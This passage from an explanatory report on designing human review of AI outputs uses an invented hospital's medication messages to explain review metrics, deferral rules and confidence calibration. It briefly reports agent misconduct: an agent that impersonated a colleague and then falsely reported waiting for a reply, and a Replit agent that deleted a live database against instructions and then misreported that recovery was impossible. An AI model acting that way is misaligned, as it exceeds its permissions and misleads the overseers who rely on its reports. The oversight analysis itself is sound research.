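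The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on it in four fields, including hiring and insulin delivery. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two official overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. These exercises only documented oversight, so they don't show whether people who use the template catch more errors.

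Interventions also differ in how much they change and for how long. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" only for temporary changes, after which the system resumes normal operation. His example is a lorry's automatic braking system, which can brake needlessly when cars merge in front. Some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the system for a set time and then signal that it was back on.

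He distinguishes six levels, ordered by how much planning they require. In the hospital, for example, a pharmacist at the first level holds a draft until a test result arrives. At the second, she rewrites it. At the third, she corrects the data or a rule for this one patient and has the system draft the message again. At the fourth, she changes a setting to see how the draft would differ. At the fifth, she holds all messages about one drug for a week while the manufacturer revises its warning. At the sixth, she does this for several drugs that patients take together, and has to check whether this affects those patients' other messages.

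Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, and has not tested them. He also notes that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind. His practical requirements are still sensible. Everyone affected should be able to tell when an intervention starts and ends, the person intervening should be able to end and undo it quickly, and the system should record what she did and why. If a pharmacist relaxes a threshold for one patient and the change stays in place unnoticed, drafts for other patients that should have waited will go out. If pharmacists keep making the same temporary change, the hospital should consider making it permanent.

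### Trigger recall, catch rate and spoil rate

An indicator is a quantity the system can measure before anyone knows whether the draft is right, such as a readability score, whether the draft mentions a dose, or an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Measuring how well the intervention point works requires knowing which drafts were wrong, so a hospital can track many indicators without knowing how many errors its reviewers stop.

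Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hospital's automatic check is weaker than in the earlier example. It still sends 240 of the day's 1,000 drafts to pharmacists, but these include only 30 of the 50 faulty ones. The pharmacists correct 24 of the 30. They also change some of the 210 sound drafts, introducing an error in six of them.

| | Sent without review | Reviewed, faulty when sent | Reviewed, sound when sent | Total |
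|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 20 | 6 | 24 | 50 |
| Sound drafts | 740 | 6 | 204 | 950 |

Three rates describe what happened:

- Trigger recall, the share of all faulty outputs that the trigger sends to a reviewer, is 30 out of 50, or 60%.
- The catch rate is 24 of the 30 faulty drafts reviewed, or 80%.
- The spoil rate, the share of sound outputs put before a reviewer that she makes wrong, is 6 out of 210, or about 3%.

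The number of faulty messages that reach patients follows from these:

errors left = all errors × (1 − trigger recall × catch rate) + sound drafts reviewed × spoil rate

Here that is 50 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) + 6 = 32, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed anything.

The formula also helps the hospital decide what to improve. In this example, a moderately better check would leave fewer errors than perfect error-catching by the pharmacists. If the pharmacists caught every faulty draft they saw, 26 errors would remain: the 20 that the check never sent them and the six they introduced. If the check instead found 40 of the 50 faulty drafts and the pharmacists worked as before, about 24 would remain.

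When reviewers see only flagged cases, trigger recall and catch rate multiply, so a weakness in either has the same effect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, assuming that an AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. When reviewers relied on the AI alone, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if either figure was lowered to 60%, and 21 did if either was raised to 100%. When ordinary review also looked for errors in unflagged cases, 24 or 25 jurisdictions reached the target at the lower figures and 27 at the higher ones. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of real caseworkers, but they suggest keeping some review that doesn't depend on the trigger.

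Two systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which two systems working alone were 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. This is probably because some systems' indicators are better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

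Trigger recall is the hardest of the three rates to measure because it depends on errors nobody has looked for. The hospital would have to check a random sample of the 760 messages that went out unreviewed. On these numbers, a sample of 100 would contain only two or three errors on average, so it could take weeks to get a stable estimate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes suitable records for AI companies that use AI in their own research. For each output, a company would log whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether someone found them during review, before the output went into use, or afterwards.

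### Why an override rate misleads

Many organisations already record how often reviewers change or reject an output, because it takes no extra work. In the example, the pharmacists overrode the system in 30 of 240 reviews, or 12.5%. A second team could also make 30 overrides but correct only six faulty drafts and introduce errors into 24 sound ones. Its override rate would be the same, but 68 faulty messages would reach patients, more than if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

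Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it. That is a good test for rubber-stamping, but it wouldn't expose the second team. Of the 240 drafts each team reviewed, 30 were faulty, so both teams' override rates exactly matched the error rate of 12.5%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. For the hospital, this would mean having a specialist judge samples of both the overrides and the approvals.

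### Planting known errors

A more direct way to measure the catch rate is to put errors into the queue on purpose and count how many the reviewers find. Airports have done this for years with software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real luggage and records whether the security officer notices them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes an EU regulation, followed by many airports, under which officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

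The method depends on the planted threats looking real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers at one European airport to rate 600 of these images. The airport's officers had detected 88% of planted threats on average, but the raters found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If officers learn to spot the flaws, their hit rate on planted threats will overstate how well they find real weapons. Planting threats also changes the task, because people miss more threats when threats are rare, and one purpose of planting is to make them more common. Officers may therefore do worse on days without planted threats.

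The result also depends on which errors are planted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI reviewers on scientific papers with planted errors and reports that detection generally rises as the errors become more blatant. An organisation could therefore raise its catch rate just by planting easier mistakes. A single average can also hide serious gaps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation of giving opioids, participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy.

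Planted errors should include some that a reader can't find from the text alone. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study that planted eight defects in an AI's data analysis. Five were visible in the text, and participants could detect the other three only by checking a claim against its evidence. The pharmacists could spot a misspelled drug name by reading, but they would have to check the kidney test to find a dose that is wrong only in light of its result.

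If the hospital planted faulty drafts before the automatic check, it could measure trigger recall and catch rate together. Software would have to remove every planted draft before release, including those nobody caught. Measuring the catch rate precisely would also take time. If 30 planted errors reached the pharmacists and they caught 80%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. With 300, the range narrows to roughly 75% to 85%, but those 300 drafts take review places from real ones.

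Planting errors doesn't measure how often reviewers spoil sound work or raise false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers, therefore used two methods. The study planted 90 errors to see what share the tool would find, and had people examine 316 flags on 60 unaltered papers to see what share were real. The hospital could similarly include drafts that a specialist had confirmed as sound, and count how many came back wrong.

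Comparing planted errors with natural ones would also be useful, though natural ones may be scarce. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites evidence that planted errors can overstate detection. Its own experiment was meant to check this, but the model that wrote the drafts made no natural errors in 140 briefs.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Two checks that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) only if their misses are independent. Misses are independent when an error that gets past the first check is no more or less likely than any other to get past the second.

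Some errors are usually harder than others for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each check misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each still misses 20% overall. But together they miss 0.25% of the easy errors and 12.25% of the hard ones, which averages 6.25%. If *m*₁(*x*) and *m*₂(*x*) are the chances that each check misses error *x*, then

P(both miss) = average of *m*₁ × average of *m*₂ + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂)

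The covariance, Cov, is positive when errors that are hard for one check to catch tend to be hard for the other. Here it adds 2.25 percentage points to the expected 4%. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, the second check catches nothing more and 20% still get through.

This calculation assumes that the checks have only difficulty in common, but they may also share information, training or habits. Two pharmacists who work without the kidney test will both approve the same wrong dose. Ghanem makes the same argument about AI models that check AI-written software, since a checker may accept the writer's flaws as normal if both models were trained on similar material. He proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and a higher ratio would indicate shared blind spots. His paper is conceptual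 and reports no new measurements of this ratio.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through models and commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93, so combining checks helped considerably, but the systems' misses were not independent. If they had been, the chance of every system missing a given error would have been below one in a thousand, yet they all missed the same seven. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, which would also add up as an organisation combines more systems.

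People who check each other's work are often less independent than the rules intend. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. According to the review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Westbrook and colleagues observed that nurses carried out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing and interviewing staff on children's wards, describes second signatures as "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and saw little point in rechecking a familiar dose. A second checker may also be prone to social loafing, which Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back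 or lean in?*, define as putting less effort into a task in a team than alone.

A hospital can measure how much a second check adds by giving two checkers the same planted errors, keeping each from seeing the other's answers, and counting the errors both miss. Suppose it plants 300 errors and each checker misses 60, a catch rate of 80%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 12 of the same errors. If they both miss 40, the second checker has caught only 20 of the 60 errors the first missed, or 33%.

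## How can uncertainty tell a system when to ask for help?

The hospital's automatic check could sort drafts by uncertainty, an estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong on each one. The basic rule for using this estimate comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision, with weights for errors, refusals and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for refusing to read a character.

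### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the probability that the system's best answer is right. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining to answer costs *c*. Then

expected cost of answering = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

expected cost of declining = *c*

The system should therefore decline when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, which is the same as *p* being below 1 − *c*.

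Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong message costs the hospital £100 on average and a pharmacist's review costs £7. Then *c* is 0.07 and the threshold is 0.93. Sending a draft that has a 90% chance of being right has an expected cost of £10, so a pharmacist should read it. At 96% the expected cost is £4, so the draft should go out. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the exact probability doesn't matter once you know which side of the threshold it is on.

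The rule assumes that all errors are equally serious, which is rarely true of medicines, and that a review carries a fixed penalty however good the reviewer is. It also needs the true value of *p*, which is difficult to estimate with deep neural networks, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. For example, if the hospital's scores were too high for messages about insulin, it could set a higher threshold for them.

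### Calibration and the risk-coverage curve

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 90 of every 100 drafts with a confidence of 0.9 are right. If the hospital's drafts with a confidence of 0.95 were right only 80% of the time, sending one out without review would save £7 but have an expected cost of £20.

Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the cases into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

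ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The result depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score avoids this by averaging (*p* − *y*)² over all cases, where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

To help a pharmacist choose which drafts to review, confidence scores need to be well calibrated and also lower for wrong drafts than for right ones. The hospital's system gets 950 of 1,000 drafts right. If it gave every draft a confidence of 0.95, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score a respectable 0.0475, but the pharmacist would have no reason to read one draft before another.

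A risk-coverage curve shows how well a score does this. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without review, starting with those it is most confident about, and risk is the error rate among those cases. The table gives five points on the curve for the hospital, using invented numbers and assuming well-calibrated scores.

| Threshold | Drafts held for review | Autonomous coverage | Faulty drafts sent unreviewed | Error rate among drafts sent unreviewed |
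|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 40 | 96% | 38 | 4.0% |
| 0.93 | 240 | 76% | 20 | 2.6% |
| 0.97 | 500 | 50% | 8 | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 800 | 20% | 1 | 0.5% |

As the threshold rises, the extra drafts sent for review are less likely to be faulty. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.93 costs £1,400 for 200 more reviews and sends 18 more faulty drafts to a pharmacist, which could save £1,800. Raising it again to 0.97 would cost another £1,820 for 260 reviews and could save only £1,200. This agrees with Chow's rule, which put the threshold at 0.93. If reviews were cheaper, the rule would set a higher threshold, but the pharmacists would still only have time for 240 drafts.

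The shape of the curve depends on the score as well as the model's accuracy. This would explain the unequal review rates that Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *READY or Not*.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule doesn't account for whether the reviewer would do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma. It is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so by Chow's rule it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues propose an alternative called learning to defer, in which the system hands over a case when the person is likely to do better than the model.

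Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the combined system as

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

Here *x* is the case as the system sees it, *y* is the right answer, *h*(*x*) is the model's answer and *m* is the reviewer's. The rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. Each 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's errors on the rest. To make the total as small as possible, the system should hand over a case whenever

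P(reviewer is right | *x*) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | *x*)

If a review also adds a penalty *c*, the system should hand a case to the reviewer only when the model's chance of being wrong exceeds the reviewer's chance of being wrong plus *c*. For a reviewer who is never wrong, this reduces to Chow's rule.

Suppose *c* is still 0.07 and one of the hospital's drafts is about a common blood thinner. The model is 90% likely to be right, and the pharmacist 99%. The model's risk of 0.10 exceeds 0.01 + 0.07, so she should review the draft. For a draft about a rare cancer drug, the model is 70% likely to be right and the ward pharmacist only 65%. The model's risk of 0.30 is less than 0.35 + 0.07. Under the rule, she doesn't review this draft, even though the model is much less certain about it. But the hospital shouldn't send a message with a 30% chance of being wrong. The formula gives this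 result because it allows only two choices, and the hospital could add a specialist or the option of sending nothing.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the model together with the hand-over rule can work better than training the model alone, estimating separately how often the reviewer is right, and comparing the two. Suppose the reviewer is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model is too simple to fit both groups. A model trained alone is fitted to both and may do badly on each. With joint training, the model can be fitted to the smaller group and the rest left to the reviewer.

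Counting errors doesn't give a smooth function that standard training methods can minimise. Mozannar and Sontag therefore give the model one extra output, "defer", and train it with

loss = −log *q*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *q*(defer)

where *q* is the share of probability the model gives each output. The first term rewards the right answer, and the second rewards deferring on examples that the reviewer got right. They prove that, with no limit on the functions the model can learn, minimising this loss leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule.

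There is less evidence that this works with real reviewers than there is theory to support it. Madras and colleagues simulated their reviewers, including one who was biased and another whose accuracy varied between groups. Mozannar and Sontag used some human labels for images, but synthetic experts for chest X-rays. A hospital would need records of what its own pharmacists decided on the same kinds of draft, along with the right answers.

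### Several reviewers with limited time

Recent work extends the rule to organisations with more than one reviewer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) develops methods for training a system to assign each case to one of several experts by weighing accuracy against cost. In the hospital, such a system could send the cancer drug to an oncology pharmacist. But training one normally requires every expert's answer to every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of answers needed by asking only some of the experts about each example.

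Reviewers' availability and accuracy also change during the day. Dang, Montreuil and Mever (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, account for clinicians who come and go with their shifts and make more mistakes when tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) bases the decision to defer on how much work the reviewer has already done, and sets upper and lower limits on the reviewer's total workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) has the system learn what each agent is good at while staying within each one's long-run capacity.

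*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can pass cases to busy experts, where the downside of handing over a case depends on the current state of the experts' queue. A draft worth reviewing at nine in the morning may not be worth reviewing at four in the afternoon, when the review would delay 60 others.

In the same study, the system learns only from feedback on cases it defers, and the feedback arrives late. The hospital's pharmacists likewise correct only the drafts they receive, so their corrections can't show whether high scores are justified.

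### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 95%. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) use these sets to decide when to escalate. The system accepts an answer if it is the only one in the set and otherwise passes the case on.

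Suppose the hospital's system must decide whether a message needs a warning about drowsiness. It has a calibration set of 99 past cases with known answers.

1. Choose a score for how strange an answer looks for a given case, such as one minus the probability the model gives it.
2. Compute this score for the right answer in each of the 99 past cases.
3. For a new case, compute it for "yes" and for "no".
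4. Drop an answer if its score would be among the five highest of the 100, counting itself. Keep it otherwise.

If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, the right answer's score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five strangest and a 95% chance of staying in the set. This holds no matter how poor the model is, but a poor model will produce many sets containing both answers. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat these cases as ambiguous, and treat an empty set, where neither answer fits, as a sign that the case is novel.

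It would be easy to conclude that 95% of the accepted answers are right. But a set with both answers is never wrong, so the errors have to fall among the other sets. Suppose that of 1,000 messages, 600 produce both answers, 400 produce one and none produce an empty set. About 50 sets will omit the right answer, all of them among the 400. The error rate for accepted answers is then 12.5%. In general, it is about

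(*n* × ε − *e*) / *s*

where *n* is the number of cases, ε the chosen error rate, *e* the number of empty sets and *s* the number of sets with one answer. The hospital can compute this without knowing which answers are right, and adjust ε until the result is acceptable. It may then have to review a great deal. In one of their tests, on a small set of data about chemicals, at most about 40% of cases could produce a single answer, so at least 60% would have gone to a reviewer.

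The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward but keeps a calibration set of adults. The right answers for children may look unusual compared with those for adults and rank among the five highest scores 30% of the time instead of 5%. If children receive 100 of the 1,000 messages, the overall rate of sets without the right answer rises from 5% to only 7.5%. The hospital could easily miss the problem unless it counted children separately.

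A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction makes the guarantee hold within each category the user defines, such as adults and children. This requires calibration cases from every category, which a newly opened ward doesn't have.

### Confidence signals from language models

These methods all need a score, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. In the table below, a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which these models produce text.

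| Signal | How to get it | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number along with its answer | One run of any model | The number depends partly on the prompt and is often too high |
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities the model assigned to its text, or to the word "true" when asked whether its answer is right | Access to these probabilities, which many commercial providers don't give | Different wordings of the same right answer divide the probability between them |
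| Agreement between samples | Run the model several times and count how often the answers match | Several runs, and a way to tell when two answers mean the same | The model can repeat the same mistake |

A model's stated confidence is the easiest measure of uncertainty to obtain, but it tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of a task about predicting how long people live, their stated confidence averaged 34% when the true probability was about 10%. A confidence threshold that works for routine prescriptions could therefore be much too low for difficult ones.

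Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. One of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the most recent models tested. Brier scores also reward accuracy, so they don't isolate calibration, but a model that scores worse than guessing shouldn't decide for itself when to ask for help.

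A confidence threshold for asking for help depends mostly on whether high scores are reliable. On the proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy at its highest confidence level was within one percentage point of the accuracy that level implied. Gemini 3.1's was off by 12 points, and for most of the models tested, high stated confidence was not a safe reason to accept an answer.

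Token probabilities may be more useful than stated confidence for small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

A model can give the same answer across repeated samples and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 samples from the 2025 GPT-4.1 family of models, taking 50 samples for each question. On 77% of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples. That answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. The largest model was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. One possible reason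 is that training after the initial stage concentrates a model's probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be right. *Position* (2026), a paper about training models for self-consistency, also reports that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

Ding also compared the three kinds of signal on 50 questions. The rank correlation with correctness (1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is no relation) was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for a token-probability measure. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. A hospital would do better to have specialists check several hundred of its own drafts, plot a risk-coverage curve for each signal, and use the signal that leaves the fewest errors at 240 reviews a day. To measure agreement, it would need to compare the doses and instructions in repeated drafts rather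 than their exact wording.

### Uncertainty in tasks with many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence in a step falls below 95% would never ask, even though about a third of its 20-step tasks would contain an error.

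Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step doesn't reliably give the risk of the whole task either. The agent may correct an earlier mistake, in which case the product understates its chance of success. Or it may build on the mistake, so that each later step is reasonable given what came before. If the hospital's agent opens the wrong patient's record, it can then calculate the dose, choose the template and write the message without making another mistake. It could be justifiably confident in each of these later steps, and the message would still be wrong.

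In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) reports that six companies' leading models stated similar confidence whether they were right or wrong. He tested them on questions about a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant material, accuracy was 92% to 100% on questions needing two linked look-ups and 38% to 71% on those needing five. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 96% on two look-ups, which would imply about 98% for each one and about 90% for five, but it scored 67% on five. The longer questions may also have been harder in other ways, and only seven needed five look-ups. Sánchez works for an AI company, and he found that several of his conclusions depended on how he graded the answers.

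*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been sensible if Alex had received the question, so the agent's uncertainty about its next step would have been a poor way to detect the failure.

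In 72% of the failed runs, the agent's log already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study concludes that independent checks of this unused evidence, or of the agent's beliefs against the real environment, could have caught most of the failures. An AI model traced the failures. The study included no successful runs, so it can't show how many false alarms such checks would raise. For the hospital, the findings suggest comparing the finished message with the patient's identity, weight and current prescription, however confident the agent was.

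### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

Escalation by uncertainty fails when the system is wrong but its confidence score is high. This is most likely in cases unlike those used to build and test the system, where a reviewer may be needed most. On the new children's ward, the model might write an adult dose in a message with a confidence of 0.99, because the message resembles thousands of correct messages to adults. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would add 260 reviews a day and still miss the error.

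Calibration gets worse on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined stated confidence with agreement between samples. The resulting score had a calibration error of 17.6 percentage points on questions like those used in training and 30.5 on others. Extra training reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2, so the error on unfamiliar questions was still slightly higher than the original error on familiar ones.

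Open problems in mathematics are an extreme case, since nobody has solved them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unproved conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled 10%. Part of the gap comes from the selection, because even if a model's estimates are right on average, choosing only the high ones will pick out many that are too high. The hospital makes a similar selection every day when it sends the highest-scoring messages without review.

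Novelty detection tries to recognise unfamiliar cases directly. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguous cases, where the model can't determine the right answer from the information it has, from novel ones, which differ greatly from its training examples. A separate filter can compare each case with the training data before the model runs. It works with any model and doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it could hold the first message for a six-year-old even if the draft would have scored 0.99.

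But such a filter uses only the similarity between cases and has no information about the model's mistakes. It can't detect an error on a familiar kind of case, such as an ordinary message to an adult whose latest kidney test is missing from the record. It will also hold unusual cases that the model would have handled correctly, which uses up review time.

Its results also depend on how it measures similarity. "Take 50 micrograms" and "take 50 milligrams" are nearly identical as text, but the second dose is a thousand times the first. Developers of language models also rarely disclose all their training data, so a hospital can't check whether a case resembles it. The hospital can instead compare the case with the drafts it used to test the system, using features that matter for safety, such as the patient's age, the drug, the dose and the ward.

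The hospital could also have pharmacists read the first messages of any new kind, whatever their scores. If 30% of messages to children were wrong, the first ten would have a 97% chance of including at least one error. If only 2% were wrong, that chance would be 18%, and pharmacists would have to read about 150 messages to raise it to 95%.

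## How do content risk and the cost of an error change the decision?

A confidence score estimates the chance that a draft is wrong, but whether a pharmacist should read the draft also depends on how much harm an error could do. Two more indicators cover that harm. Content risk is how much harm a kind of content or action could do, regardless of the system's confidence. The cost of an error is the loss if a wrong output takes effect, including what it takes to undo it.

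Content risk and the cost of an error usually rise together, but not always. Insulin doses have a high content risk everywhere in the invented hospital, but the cost of a wrong dose is lower on a ward, where a nurse checks it before the injection, than at home, where the patient injects it alone. The system can often detect content risk from the draft, but the cost also depends on who will act on the message and what other safeguards exist.

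| | Low content risk | High content risk |
|---|---|---|
| System is confident | A reminder to bring the medicine box to the next appointment. Send it. | A routine dose of a blood thinner. The decision depends on how far the hospital can trust the confidence score. |
| System is unsure | A choice between two friendly greetings. Send either. | An insulin dose for a patient whose kidney test is missing. Hold it for a pharmacist. |

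If the hospital sorted drafts by uncertainty alone, it would hold the greeting and release the blood thinner message. Sorting by content alone would treat the two dose messages the same, although the insulin dose is much more likely to be wrong.

### Scoring content

Commercial safety filters score content by category. Google's *Safety and content filters*, in its cloud documentation, lists hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each category, the filter estimates how likely a text is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, and grades each as negligible, low, medium or high. In the standard method, the filter blocks a text if either score reaches the level the customer has chosen. These adjustable filters are off by default for recent Gemini models.

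The filters in Google's other interface for the same family of models block content based only on the probability that it is unsafe, according to Google's *Safety settings*. In the documentation's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. A customer who assumes that "high" refers to severity could set the filter wrongly.

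These filters would do little to solve the hospital's main problem, because their probability score estimates how likely a text is to belong to a harmful category, not whether it is correct. A polite message that gives ten times the right dose of insulin would probably pass all four categories, so the hospital needs its own severity grades.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, offers a model for such grades. Its five classes of error range from cosmetic to critical for safety, compliance or the law. The class depends on how people will use the information. A wrong date matters moderately in a search index but can be critical if it sets a filing deadline. Similarly, "take with food" is minor advice for many medicines but essential for a few.

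Two people may still grade the same content differently, so some scales give fixed examples. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates the impact of AI agents in finance from 1 to 10. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, one that makes recommendations to a person with authority to decide scores 5, and one that writes directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. The head of the business line sets the score and the chief risk officer countersigns it, which is a sensible precaution because a manager who benefits from automation has a reason to score its risks low.

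### Scoring an agent's actions

The harm an AI agent can cause depends on what its action does as well as on the action's content. Chen and colleagues point out that even a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion for how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper about insuring agents, proposes default scores for how irreversible different actions are:

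| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Writing to a file that keeps earlier versions | 0.10 |
| Deleting something that can be restored | 0.70 |
| Sending an email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Deleting permanently | 1.00 |

Organisations should change these defaults where backups or approval steps make an action easier to undo. The scale doesn't measure harm, since a message about parking and one about insulin both score 0.80.

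*AURA-Eval* (2026) therefore scores the harm an action does separately from its circumstances. These include how many people or files the action touches directly, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can stop it in time, and whether anyone can undo it, including its real-world consequences as well as the changes to data. Suppose the hospital's agent edits a template used for 300 messages a day. The edit touches only one file, but it could do far more damage than a mistake in a single message.

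The decision also depends on whose property the action affects. If the agent overwrites its own draft, the hospital loses a little work, but if it changes a record at the patient's local surgery, the hospital may not know who has relied on the old entry and may have no right to restore it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends matching human intervention to an action's sensitivity as well as its risk and reversibility.

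The agent shouldn't judge whether an action can be reversed. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a draft is wrong, *L* the loss if the error takes effect, *k* the cost of a review, and *d* the reviewer's catch rate. Then

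expected loss without review = *p* × *L*

expected loss with review = *k* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Subtracting one from the other shows that review pays when

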